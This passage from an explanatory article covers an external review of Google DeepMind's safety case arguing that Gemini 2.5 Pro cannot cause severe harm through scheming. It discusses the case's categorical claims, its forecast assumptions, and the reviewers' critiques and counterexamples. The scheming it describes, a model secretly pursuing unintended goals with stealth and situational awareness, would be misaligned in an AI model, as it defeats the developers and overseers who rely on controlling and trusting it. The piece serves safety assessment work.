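Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals DeepMind did not intend. Bloomfield and Rushby note on their website that the case follows no specific method. Six outside reviewers examined the case using Assurance 2.0 and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

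The main claims are categorical. One is that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. Another is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

According to the reviewers, the company also makes a forecast about later models in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the dangerous level of capability either. It therefore relies on a safety margin and an assumption instead of stating a probability. The reviewers object that the company is actively trying to improve some of these capabilities. They want it to justify how long the safety case remains valid and to say what behaviour would invalidate the case.

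Two of the reviewers also tried weighing the evidence by asking whether it was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false. They found the exercise valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but called the outputs "not directly useful". The review's corresponding author, Stephen Barrett, also led the earlier work that gave the withdrawal claim its 0.8. That work similarly concluded that numbers are hard to obtain, but that trying to obtain them can improve a safety case.

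One published case is weak evidence of what other developers do. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal for training runs treats full safety cases as an aspiration, so it offers little guidance on how a finished case would handle a forecast.

The review also shows a drawback of avoiding probabilities. Google DeepMind's argument includes the claim that humans under normal oversight "cannot" cause severe harm. The reviewers could refute this with counterexamples alone, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. (Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.) One counterexample would not have refuted a claim that such harm is rare, but the developer would then have had to say how rare. A single failure would also disprove a flat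 promise to withdraw a system within a day.
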